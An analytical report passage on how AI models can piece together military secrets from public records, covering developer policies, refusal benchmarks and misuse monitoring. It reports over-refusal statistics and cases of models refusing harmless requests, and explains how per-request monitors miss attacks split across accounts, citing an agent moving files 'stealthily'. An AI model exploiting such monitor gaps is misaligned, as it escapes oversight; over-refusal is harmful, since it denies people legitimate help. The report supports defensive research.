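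The hold has eased but not fully ended. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced the restoration on 5 July, but in late August Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described reporters as lacking images. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes a November opinion piece in The New York Times, says that Planet had restored only part of the access by then. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, restricted its images too, but attributed this to its own policies.

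The hold probably protected few people. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company, though a purchase through a reseller may leave none. Iran also had its own satellite, and Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. In September, Middle East Monitor's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 soldiers* (2026) reported that the United States had connected Chinese pictures to a deadly attack. Still, daily pictures from 200 satellites would have been a useful addition to Iran's own, so the hold probably made Iran's work a little harder.

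The government had an easier task in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan. Only one commercial satellite could photograph the country in high resolution, and the Pentagon bought all of its available time.

### What the hold cost reporters

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), from a network of investigative journalists, explains how news organizations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the school, and videos to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. President Trump denied US involvement, but according to later news reports, a US military investigation concluded that the United States was responsible.

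The reporters had obtained their images before Planet's first delay, so they still had the evidence on Minab, but the hold deprived them of the same evidence about later strikes. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours, while people are still disputing what happened. Even Planet's shortest delay, 96 hours, was longer than that. Press and military interests conflict here because a fresh picture of a damaged air base is useful to a reporter and to a missile crew for the same few days.

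The conflict is much weaker after two weeks, when the aircraft in a picture have probably moved. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and suspected that embarrassment was behind the indefinite hold. A military argument for holding pictures longer is that Iran could use them to see which buildings it had hit, but Iran had already released its own satellite images of more than a hundred successful strikes. By then the indefinite hold was keeping the damage from the American public more than from Iran. The Washington Post used Iran's images, along with older ones from Planet, to count 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged.

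The US block on satellite images also cut off people investigating possible war crimes, monitoring Iran's nuclear program and assessing what refugees need, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). Free European images filled some of the gap, but they are too coarse to show what kind of building was destroyed or which weapon hit it.

### Coarser detail

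A publisher can also replace a precise statement with a vaguer one that is still true. Al Ameen tested this on 188 facts he had written into news articles about his invented firms. One article said that the board of directors had final approval of major decisions, and his program replaced the board with the firm's "senior governance". The table shows how many of the 188 facts each of the four language models could still find.

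| Change to the articles | Characters changed | Facts each model found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 114 to 158 |
| Coarser wording | 12,612 | 0 or 1 |
| Deletion of the sentence | 21,111 | 0 or 1 |
| Neutral true sentences added | 10,252 | 119 to 162 |

Less specific wording hid the facts as well as deletion did, required 40 percent less editing, and left no conspicuous gap. The program still had to delete two of the 188 facts because of a defect in how it read the new wording. Burying the facts among harmless sentences did nothing to hide them.

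Al Ameen points out that this was an easy test because each fact appeared in exactly one sentence, so changing that sentence removed the only statement of it. The models could still roughly infer one of the hidden facts from an unchanged sentence nearby. He has not yet tested coarser wording on facts that several records support, as is usually the case with an operation.

The Vessa aviation authority could apply the same idea by closing the airspace over Vessa and four neighboring islands together, which would still keep airliners out of the battle. But if it closed such a large area only before an attack, the size of the area would reveal the attack, so it would have to close the airspace over all five islands whenever any one of them needed a closure. Suppose each island would otherwise have a closure in 10 percent of ordinary weeks, independently of the others. The airspace over Vessa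 would then be closed in 41 percent of ordinary weeks and 67 percent of operation weeks, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.6.

With the roster delayed as well, the gang would estimate only a 3 percent chance of an operation. If it also found the blood order, its estimate would rise to 12 percent and it would post the guards. The blood order was not worth hiding while the other records were public, but now it is, so the navy has to repeat its risk assessment after each change. Under this plan, airlines would have to fly detours in four weeks out of ten.

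### Removal, and why silence is a sign

Deleting records protects a secret only if no remaining record supports it. In another of Al Ameen's tests, sixteen invented people each had two records of how many children they had and two of which email provider they used. With one record of each pair deleted, his program still answered all 32 questions correctly. Deleting both left it without evidence, but guessing the most common answer was still right 22 times.

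A missing record can also reveal more than the record itself. Suppose the navy asks the harbor office to leave the roster blank before an operation, and the office does so in 60 percent of operation weeks. In other weeks the roster is blank 2 percent of the time, because the website fails. A blank roster then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the gang's estimate from 2 to 38 percent. The tug booking that the blank roster was meant to hide would have raised the estimate to only 11 percent.

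In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program. Soviet spies had already reported on British research, but Flyorov didn't have their reports.

People noticed Planet's first restriction just as quickly. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Economist, reports that on 6 March a researcher found that pictures of the Iranian coast, available the day before, had disappeared. Their disappearance revealed little because the war was already a week old. If Planet had withdrawn its pictures of the Gulf on 26 February, before the war began, that could have warned Iran.

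The remedy is to delay or withhold the same information whether or not there is an operation to hide. If a harbor office always publishes a day late, or never publishes naval bookings, the gang learns nothing new from its silence in the week of the attack. Such a rule has to be in place long before anyone needs it, and people with no secret to keep must put up with it all year.

### Limits on the display of flight data

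The FAA runs two programs that make aircraft harder to follow. Under Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD), an owner can ask the FAA to keep an aircraft's flights off public websites. Tracking companies that receive flight data from the FAA must agree not to display the listed aircraft. Under the Privacy ICAO Address program (PIA), the owner gets a temporary code to broadcast in place of the aircraft's permanent one, so nobody can use the code to look up the owner in the public register. (ICAO is the United Nations aviation agency, whose rules give each aircraft its code.) PIA covers only American-registered aircraft flying in US airspace.

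Both measures cost the owner little and stop a casual viewer from tracking the aircraft. But the aircraft still broadcasts, and sites such as ADS-B Exchange, which get their data from hobbyists' receivers, never agreed with the FAA to hide aircraft on the LADD list. Even if an aircraft's signal doesn't include its position, several receivers can locate it by comparing when the signal reached them.

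A temporary code hides the owner only until someone links the code to the aircraft, for example by seeing which hangar the aircraft leaves from. Jack Sweeney, a student who published the flights of Elon Musk's jet, kept following it after it began using such codes. The programs can also make an aircraft stand out. If a jet appears on an independent site but not on one that follows the FAA's list, its owner has probably asked for privacy, and some independent sites let users display only those aircraft.

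The surer method is to switch off the ADS-B transmitter, which the FAA allows on sensitive government missions. This makes flying less safe, because ADS-B is designed to give crews and controllers a better picture of air traffic. In January 2025, an Army helicopter that was not broadcasting ADS-B collided with an airliner over Washington, and 67 people died. Controllers could still see the helicopter on radar, so the missing broadcast was at most one of several causes.

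### Routine activity as cover

The navy can make an unusual trace common instead of hiding it. About ten extra night bookings a year would raise the share of ordinary weeks with night tugs from 10 to 30 percent and cut the likelihood ratio from 6 to 2. Another fifteen would bring it down to 1, so an observer would learn nothing from the tugs. The first bookings therefore lower the ratio the most.

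But the gang can still see the blood order and the closure, which together leave its estimate at 29 percent even when the tugs are worthless as evidence. Two full exercises a year, each with tugs, blood and a closure, would also lower the estimate from 71 to 29 percent, because they copy the whole pattern. Twenty-five lone tug bookings would probably cost less than two exercises, though the exercises would also train the crews.

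Egypt used this method before the October 1973 war. It repeatedly moved troops up to the Suez Canal for exercises, and in May Israel mobilized at considerable expense for an attack that didn't come. In October Egypt presented its preparations as another exercise. Israeli intelligence rated war unlikely almost until the attack, partly because of the exercises and partly because its analysts believed Egypt would not fight until it had better weapons against Israel's air force.

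Exercises fail as cover when the real operation needs something they never did. If the hospital cancels routine surgery only during a real attack, the gang can tell the attack from an exercise by that record alone. Frequent exercises also keep an adversary nervous and may provoke the reaction the navy wanted to avoid.

### Decoys

A decoy is activity meant to support a wrong conclusion, such as the flight of bombers west over the Pacific in June 2025. Al Ameen tested whether a program could plan decoys against an AI reader. The test used sixteen invented people, each with a log of online activity. A statistical program estimated from each log when the person usually woke up and went to sleep. The planning program added about 14 harmless searches per person at misleading hours.

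| Log | First program, correct of 32 | Second program, correct of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 16 |
| With planned decoys | 11 | 18 |

Adding the same number of searches at random times reduced the first program's score only to 20, so the choice of times mattered. But the second program, which the planner had never seen, did slightly better with the decoys than without them. The first program looked for the most common hour, while the second took the median, the middle value. If the median had been too late, the extra early-morning searches would have moved it closer to the correct hour. An observer with an older copy of the log could undo the decoys completely.

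The numbers are small, and they concern a wake-up time rather than a naval operation. But the navy would have the same problem, because it doesn't know which model the gang uses or how that model weighs evidence. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army in southeast England to make Germany expect an attack at Calais. They controlled the German agents in Britain and could read many German messages, so they could check whether the deception was working. A navy that plants decoys for an unknown chatbot gets no such feedback. It should at least test the decoys against several models, including some that it did not use for planning.

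### False data aimed at AI analysis

Planting a false record costs less than building a decoy fleet. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as armies use AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy, with potentially serious consequences for civilians who use it. An AI agent that reads thousands of pages can't easily phone the harbor to check one entry, so it may base its conclusions on a false roster or ship position.

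A defender who releases false data can't control who believes it. A false ship position reaches nearby captains as well as the enemy, and false satellite images could send an aid convoy down a road that no longer exists. The data may also fool the defender's own side. Bresnick and Probasco note that the US military uses an AI system called Maven for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. An ally's analysts may be reading the same public data without knowing which records are false, and warning them all would let more people know the secret.

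Al Ameen rules out false or misleading statements about important facts in his defenses, and the Vessa example shows why a navy might do the same. Suppose the aviation authority posts five false closures a year, doubling the share of ordinary weeks with a closure. The likelihood ratio of a closure falls from 5 to 2.5, and the gang's estimate from all three records falls from 71 to 55 percent, still far above the level at which it posts guards. Half of the warnings in ordinary weeks would be false, so airlines would pay for pointless detours, and a pilot who learned to doubt the warnings might fly over Vessa on the morning of the battle. Two real exercises a year would lower the gang's estimate much further without any false warnings.

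## Deciding what a model should answer

Some traces have to stay public, such as the warning that keeps airliners away from Vessa. How easily the gang can draw conclusions from these traces depends partly on the companies whose models it uses. A company can have its model answer a question in full, answer less precisely, or refuse, but the company has to choose without knowing which operations are real.

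### The developers' rules

The main American developers publish lists of forbidden uses. The current ones are Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026). SpaceXSI is the new name of xAI, the company behind Grok.

| Developer | Closest rules | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking of "a person or their property" without consent; no interfering with military bases | Journalism and aggregated analysis; special contracts with governments |
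| OpenAI | No national security, law enforcement or intelligence work without approval; no profiling of individuals from private information | Partners that OpenAI approves |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent | Education, documentary work, science, art, or a larger public benefit |
| SpaceXSI | No espionage, stalking or doxing (publishing someone's private details) | None stated |

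None of the four policies mentions inferring a military operation from public records. The closest rules mostly protect individuals, and their scope is often unclear. Anthropic forbids tracking people through old data as well as in real time, which would cover tracing an admiral's private jet through last year's flight records. A warship is not a person's property, but the policy lists "battlefield management" among its examples of forbidden tracking, so Anthropic may have meant to cover some military uses. SpaceXSI doesn't define espionage, so a user could cite the *Heine* ruling to argue that collecting public facts with Grok is allowed.

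OpenAI's approval rule is the broadest, but it depends on the user's purpose. A shipping agent and the gang's lookout could ask the same question about tugs, but only the lookout would break the rule. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the company's rules to agents. It forbids using sensitive personal details to compile profiles of people and conducting mass surveillance across many websites to target someone. An agent that reads a tug roster, a blood order and an airspace notice does neither of these things.

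Developers do recognize the mosaic effect when it threatens a person's privacy. In a statement quoted by techyes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about AI and national security has concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, which may explain why military inference gets less attention. Among other measures, they want developers to remove personal data from the training data of commercial models. That could make individual soldiers harder to find, but it wouldn't protect the Vessa operation, because none of the relevant records is about a person and an agent would find them on the web.

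### Instructions for the models

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) rules out any use of its models for mass surveillance. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update in August 2026 but list no change about surveillance or inference.

Under the Model Spec, a user's stated intent can change whether a model should answer. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should calculate it, but if the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives to build one, it should refuse. When the intent is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, the model should usually assume the best. It should never ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse. This spares honest people questions that liars would get past anyway, but it also means that the model may help a gang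 member who plans to ambush the marines, as long as they don't mention the plan.

A good reason for asking doesn't always help either. The Model Spec allows no "good cause" exception for restricted content. According to the commentator thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, this content includes information hazards and sensitive personal data. If OpenAI treated the live position of a military unit as an information hazard, a reporter would get no more than anyone else. OpenAI also concedes that a model can't easily prevent people from misusing its answers later. It deals with such misuse mainly outside the model, by monitoring how people use its services.

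Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives an example from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). If someone asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, Claude should assume they are concerned about safety and answer. If someone asks for instructions to make such a gas at home, it should be more hesitant. Wording helps less with military inferences. "Which waters should ferries avoid on 12 May?" sounds more like a safety question than "Where will the marines land?", but the gang could learn where to wait from a good answer to either. The legal scholar Yuval Shany calls the constitution's section on Anthropic's more specific guidelines "very brief and abstract", according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

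### What a developer can weigh

Timing usually matters most. Before an operation, an answer can help an enemy prepare. Afterward, the operation is no longer secret, although the methods may still be worth protecting. How quickly an answer loses its value depends on the target. A ship sailing at 20 knots can be 480 nautical miles away a day later, so yesterday's position is of little use for aiming a missile. A radar plane may stay parked in the same place for weeks, so an old position can still be useful.

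A live location is more dangerous than a general forecast because someone can use it immediately to kill the people there. A forecast usually concerns a political decision and relies on public news. Precision also matters, because a gang that already expects an attack at some point gains little from hearing that one is likely this year but would gain a lot from learning the day and the beach. Scale matters because an agent that watches a thousand harbors can find operations nobody suspected. A developer may need to look for patterns across requests to notice such monitoring.

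Who is asking also matters, but the developer can rarely check, so in practice it chooses one answer for everyone who types the same words. Suppose 10,000 people ask where the marines are, and one of them belongs to the gang. Refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the combined loss to the other 9,999. If the gang had a 90 percent chance of finding the answer without the model, refusing prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. To justify refusing, the harm would then have to be about 100,000 times as great as one honest user's loss. So it matters how much the model adds to a search engine. A developer could measure this by giving people an hour to answer the same questions, some with the model and some with a search engine alone.

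Checking users' identities would let the developer treat them differently. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity and life science professionals apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar program for newsrooms would help large newspapers, but a freelancer on Vessa might not qualify. A reporter investigating the government might also not want to register with a company that sells to governments.

### A reporter asks who struck a building

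Suppose a missile hits a clinic during the landing on Vessa. A month later, a reporter asks a model who was responsible and gives it photographs of the fragments, satellite images and both sides' statements.

The best argument for a full answer is that governments sometimes deny responsibility, as President Trump did over the school in Minab, and reporters need evidence to challenge them. A less specific answer would name the type of missile and the forces that have it, but not the unit that fired it, so a mistake would be less likely to provoke revenge against the wrong people. The best argument for refusing is that the fighting may not be over, and the gang could use an analysis of the damage to learn how the navy's weapons work and where they miss.

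The full answer seems right here because the clinic's location and the time of the strike are no longer secret, and the gang can inspect the rubble itself. The model should explain how strong the evidence is and claim no more than it supports. If the fragments identify only the type of missile, the model can honestly give only the coarser answer.

### A forecaster asks for the odds of war

A forecaster wants the probability that two countries will go to war this year. A full answer gives a number and the reasons for it, which could help aid workers, shipping companies and citizens prepare, but it gives an attacker's target very little warning of when an attack will come. A 30 percent chance of war over a year, spread evenly, is about 0.7 percent in any given week, which is far too low for the gang on Vessa to post extra guards.

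A coarser answer, such as "between 15 and 40 percent", would not imply more knowledge than the model has. The case for refusing is that a figure from a famous chatbot could start a panic or convince a nervous government that its enemy is about to strike. OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies The Jerusalem Post's test as a hazard for roughly this reason, but notes that it caused no harm.

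When a question covers a whole year, the model should give the number, with a range if it is unsure. People can already read similar forecasts on prediction markets and forecasting sites, and refusing would mostly make public debate less informed. But a user can keep asking follow-up questions to get a more precise date, as The Jerusalem Post did, so the developer needs a rule that limits how precise the final answer can be, regardless of which questions led to it.

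### A user asks where a unit is now

A user might name a company of marines and ask for its current position. The best argument for answering is that civilians may need to know which places to avoid, and refusing hides nothing from a competent enemy if the position is already on a ship-tracking site. A coarser answer could give the unit's home base, its officially announced deployments and any public safety warnings, which would help civilians almost as much as an exact position.

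The argument for refusal is much stronger than in the other cases. An enemy could use the answer within hours, and nobody could take it back. A wrong answer might be just as deadly if it led the gang to fire its rockets at a school. Most honest users would lose little from a refusal. A marine's mother, for example, could contact the unit's family office instead.

The developer should therefore have the model withhold the exact position and offer the coarser answer. This should apply even if each trace is public, because an agent may be the first to combine them. But if the navy has announced that the ship will be open to visitors on Saturday, the model can repeat the announcement.

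### A watchdog compares contract notices

A group that monitors military spending gives a model 400 contract notices and asks which prices look inflated and whether any purchases point to a facility the government hasn't disclosed.

Comparing many procurement notices is the only way to find some kinds of waste and abuse, and it helped expose the camps in Xinjiang. A full answer makes such work much easier. A less detailed answer could report the suppliers, prices and patterns but omit exact sites and future delivery dates. The best argument for refusing is that this task deliberately uses the mosaic effect, and an enemy posing as a watchdog could use the same comparison to find a new base.

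The developer should let the model fully answer a watchdog group's questions about past contracts. A rule against comparing large numbers of records would hurt the group more than a spy who needed only three records. For purchases that show where a particular unit will be next week, a less detailed answer is better. The group can investigate an inflated fuel price without knowing which pier the fuel will go to on 11 May.

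### How often models refuse

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of refusals on military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask, and the researchers tested 31 public models on them. The table shows results for six. "Evaded" means the model changed the subject or gave only a vague reply. In the remaining cases, the model gave a blank reply or said it didn't know.

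| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 2.9% | 96.7% | 0.3% |

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these refusal rates are not typical. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable. Their program counted any reply without a phrase such as "I can't" as an answer, which may have included some useless replies. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves, since every model got the same questions.

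*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, found hardly any refusals. The highest refusal rate of any model was 1.7 percent, or nine questions. GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3 percent for accuracy on that test but refused 94.7 percent of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 was the public model most willing to answer the veterans' questions, yet it had one of the highest refusal rates in *ARMOR 2025*. A model's refusal rate on military questions therefore means very little without the questions themselves. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern rules such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees, so refusing could keep someone from learning what the law requires.

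Models can refuse many harmless requests in fields that developers consider dangerous, such as biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless research requests 91.7 percent of the time. That figure covers only 12 requests, tried five times each, but even a much lower rate would be a serious nuisance to a biologist. Across all requests, including riskier ones, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6 percent. Framing also mattered, and one change to it raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6 to 86.7 percent.

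None of these tests was designed to measure how models handle inferences about operations from public records. A developer could build such a test from pairs of similar requests, for example one about last month's strike and one about tonight's. The test would have to count both the harmful requests the model answers and the legitimate ones it refuses, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first count.

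Over-refusal does the most harm to people who investigate the powerful. If a chatbot refuses to answer, a soldier can ask a superior and an intelligence agency can negotiate a contract with the developer, but a local reporter who wants to know who bombed a clinic may have no other expert to ask. The usual argument for refusing, that reporters managed before chatbots existed and that a delayed article is better than a dead marine, is a good reason to withhold the current position of troops but doesn't justify refusing questions about last month's events.

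### When a refusal confirms a guess

A refusal can itself be a trace. Suppose a gang member asks whether the navy will land on Vessa on 12 May, and the model refuses 90 percent of the time when the guess is right and 10 percent of the time when it is wrong. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the gang's estimate of the probability of a landing that day from 2 to 16 percent, which is enough for the gang to post extra guards.

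A model could behave this way even if it was never given the secret. It might search the web first and refuse only if it finds convincing evidence, or a government might have asked the developer to block questions about one particular island. In either case, the gang could ask about five islands and see which one the model won't discuss. The developer can prevent this by applying the same rule to every island and every date, and by having the model decide from the question before it looks at the evidence. This follows the same principle as always publishing the tug roster a day late, and it has the same drawback, since the model will also refuse many people who ask about islands where nothing is happening. If the model gives less precise answers instead of refusing, it must do so for every island too. If it names a day for four islands and only a month for Vessa, the gang can infer that Vessa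 is the one being protected.

At present, refusals are too erratic to confirm much. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested the models on 1,047 machine-written questions, many of them unanswerable because they contained invented terms or left out essential facts. One was about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment, without naming a carrier. gpt-oss-120b refused 98.9 percent of the questions on safety grounds and almost never replied that it lacked the information, so its refusal doesn't show that it had an answer to withhold. The gang may not know this, however, and a newspaper could still report that a chatbot had "refused to deny" an attack.

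Explaining a refusal helps users, but it can also reveal more than the refusal alone. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. A model that says "That operation is too sensitive to discuss" would confirm that the operation exists. "I don't give the current positions of military units" explains the refusal without revealing anything about Vessa, as long as the model applies that rule to every unit. In its Model Spec, OpenAI also tells models to avoid confirming or denying that they have confidential instructions. This protects a list of blocked topics from a user who asks about it directly, but not from one who tries topic after topic.

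### Whose secrets count

People in many countries use the same chatbots, so a developer that protects military secrets has to decide which countries' secrets to protect. One option is to protect those of its own country and that country's allies. OpenAI comes close to this in its principles for work with governments. It gives priority to the United States and its allies and does not exclude intelligence or military operations, though it also says its duty is to all of humanity. One reason for this option is that a company has to obey the laws where it is based, and another is that rival countries may not protect its country's forces in return. But if a chatbot helped people find Vessa's marines and not American ones, users in other countries would have good reason to regard it as a branch of American intelligence.

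Protecting every government's secrets equally would be fairer to governments but worse for many other people. A model that protected China's and Russia's secrets would have helped hide the camps in Xinjiang and the coming invasion of Ukraine.

A better rule would protect people of any nationality from someone who could use the answer to kill them. The model would not give the live position of any country's soldiers, but it could answer questions about a government's past conduct, spending or prisons. The hardest objection to answer is that this rule protects an invading army as much as the people it invades. A villager who asks where the enemy's tanks are may want to flee, and a refusal could be fatal. The model could instead give a less precise answer that lists the areas under attack and the official evacuation routes, which would help the villager more than a tank's coordinates. This would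 not help a villager who wanted to fight back, which remains a weakness of the rule.

Special access for governments makes the problem worse. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for government customers, and OpenAI can approve intelligence work that it forbids to everyone else. OpenAI's principles protect people from their own government by excluding mass domestic surveillance, but they don't protect one country's secrets from another country's intelligence service. If a small country has no contract, a model could refuse to answer its reporters but give a stronger neighbor the full answer.

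OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) argues that many of these questions should be decided through the democratic process, not by companies alone. This is reasonable, but American law leaves most inferences from public records unrestricted, so for now developers make these decisions whenever they release a model.

### Models and firms that don't refuse

A refusal protects little if the gang can get the answer elsewhere, such as from a company like MizarVision. In the veterans' test, some open-weight models were among the most likely to answer and others were among the least likely. But the gang needs only one that answers, and DeepSeek R1 answered two-thirds of the veterans' questions.

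A refusal achieves more when the inference is harder. Almost any recent model can read a tug roster, a blood order and an airspace notice when given all three, so a refusal by the best model would barely delay the gang. Searching thousands of pages for the three that matter is harder. Open-weight models lag the best models by a few months, and for such tasks that delay may be enough, because an operation may need to stay secret for only a few weeks.

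The harm a refusal does to honest users should count for more when an attacker could easily get the answer elsewhere. Refusing to give a military unit's exact position does so little harm to most people that even briefly delaying an attacker may justify it. Refusing to compare contract notices could end a watchdog group's investigation, while a foreign intelligence service would download another model.

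## Detecting harmful aggregation across many requests

Rules for single answers can stop a model from telling the gang where the marines will land, but the gang can also ask for the facts it needs to work that out. A gang member might ask a chatbot when the tugs are working at the main port, then what the military hospital is buying, then where the airspace is closed. The only suspicious thing is that one person is asking all three questions, because shipping agents, medical suppliers and pilots ask such questions every day. A developer that refused them all would have a useless product.

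### Why a check on one request misses the mosaic

Developers use monitors, which are programs that score users' requests and the model's actions for signs of misuse. A monitor that scores each request alone can't detect someone piecing together a secret across many requests. Making the monitor more capable helps little, because most of the evidence is in the other requests.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard monitor on difficult hacking exercises. The monitor caught an agent practically every time when it worked through the steps of an exercise in one conversation, but only about 20 percent of the time when the steps were split across separate accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a similar weakness in practice.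 Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently on small pieces of the same work in later sessions.

### What a monitor can watch instead

A developer can start by having the monitor read whole conversations. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors on agents that operate a computer by themselves. The monitors did worse on the agents' actions than on ordinary malicious prompts, probably because a single small action, such as copying a file, has too little context to show harm. Having the monitors summarize each action and combine the summaries into a report on the overall pattern, a method Anthropic had proposed, raised their success rate. A newer Claude model gained more from this than an older one.

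An agent also gives a monitor more to read than a person does, because it writes out its reasoning and fetches particular pages. In one of these tests, an agent copied pictures into an upload folder. The commands looked like housekeeping, but in its reasoning the agent described the task as moving the images "stealthily". The monitors did worse when the researchers hid the reasoning from them. An agent that plans a comparison of tug bookings with blood orders will often write down its purpose, which a human reader can keep private.

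Detecting aggregation spread over weeks requires a record of each account for that long. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over many sessions, argues that monitors should focus less on guessing a user's intent and more on what the user has already got the model to produce. For Vessa, the record might note that the answers so far have given the user a place and an hour but not a purpose. That user's next question then matters more than the same question from a new user. The study also warns against reducing a history to a single measure, because the relevant signal can get lost among unrelated material.

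Several people may share the work, so a monitor can also compare accounts. Brown and colleagues' monitor does this in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents the meaning, and places it in a group with similar requests from all users.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries. Several moderate scores can trigger a review even if no single one would.
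4. A language model reads the related entries together and decides whether to allow the latest request.

For example, using invented numbers, the system might refuse any request that scores above 0.8 and review any group of requests whose three highest scores add up to more than 1. Questions about tugs, blood and airspace that score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 would each pass, but their scores add up to 1.05, so the system would review the group.

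In simulated traffic, this monitor caught divided attacks about 30 percent earlier than a standard one and added almost no delay to about 99 percent of requests. It would probably do less well on a mosaic. The steps of a hacking task tend to resemble each other because they serve the same technical goal, but a blood order and an airspace notice may share only a date. A system that groups requests by meaning could put the order with medicine and the notice with aviation.

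Another weakness of grouping by topic is that news also makes people ask related questions. If a newspaper reports that the navy is gathering ships, thousands of people will ask about Vessa on the same day, and an innocent user could get a refusal because of what strangers asked.

### Ten thousand false alarms

The larger difficulty is that very few users are spies. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It flags 90 harmful accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by 900, but those odds start at about 1 to 100,000.

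Catching more of the harmful accounts would barely change this. If a monitor caught all 100, still only 1 percent of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise that to about 8 percent.

A second review helps much more. In the table, a stronger model reads the full history of every flagged account and keeps 80 percent of the harmful ones and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then confirm 90 percent of the remaining harmful accounts and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the remaining harmless ones.

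| After this stage | Harmful accounts | Harmless accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Stronger model | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Human reviewers | 65 | 10 | 87% |

At half an hour per case, people would need about 5,000 hours to review everything the first monitor flagged, which is more than two years' work for one person. Reviewing only the cases left after the second stage would take 136 hours, but the system would then miss 35 of the 100 harmful accounts instead of 10.

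The calculation assumes that the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose half of the 10,000 harmless accounts belong to reporters, researchers and ship enthusiasts whose work looks like spying, and the stronger model keeps 40 percent of them, along with 1 percent of the rest. It would then pass on 2,050 harmless accounts with the 72 harmful ones, so only 3 percent of the accounts it flagged would be harmful. A reviewer who sees only the first monitor's summary will tend to repeat its errors, so the second stage needs new evidence, such as the sources an agent opened or how the person used earlier answers.

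Checking repeatedly also adds false alarms. If the monitor rescored every account each week and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 5 percent of harmless users, or half a million people, at least once a year.

Published tests are much easier than the example above. Brown and colleagues mixed 10 or 100 harmless conversations with each harmful one, while the example has 100,000 harmless accounts for each harmful one. Their monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew. Their standard monitor caught nearly all the attacks within a single conversation, but with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per session. If each of the 10 million users had one session, that rate would produce 500,000 false alarms.

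### What developers have caught

The closest published case to the Vessa gang is in Anthropic's September report. An account linked to Iran used Claude to collect public data and develop targeting recommendations against American naval forces in the region. The material included ship and aircraft identifiers, tools for searching satellite images, a list of websites that revealed naval movements, and names of personnel from military photo captions. Anthropic banned the account, built new detection tools and informed government authorities. Anthropic doesn't say whether the recommendations were accurate or whether anyone acted on them. The case is still strong evidence that state-linked users will try this with a commercial chatbot.

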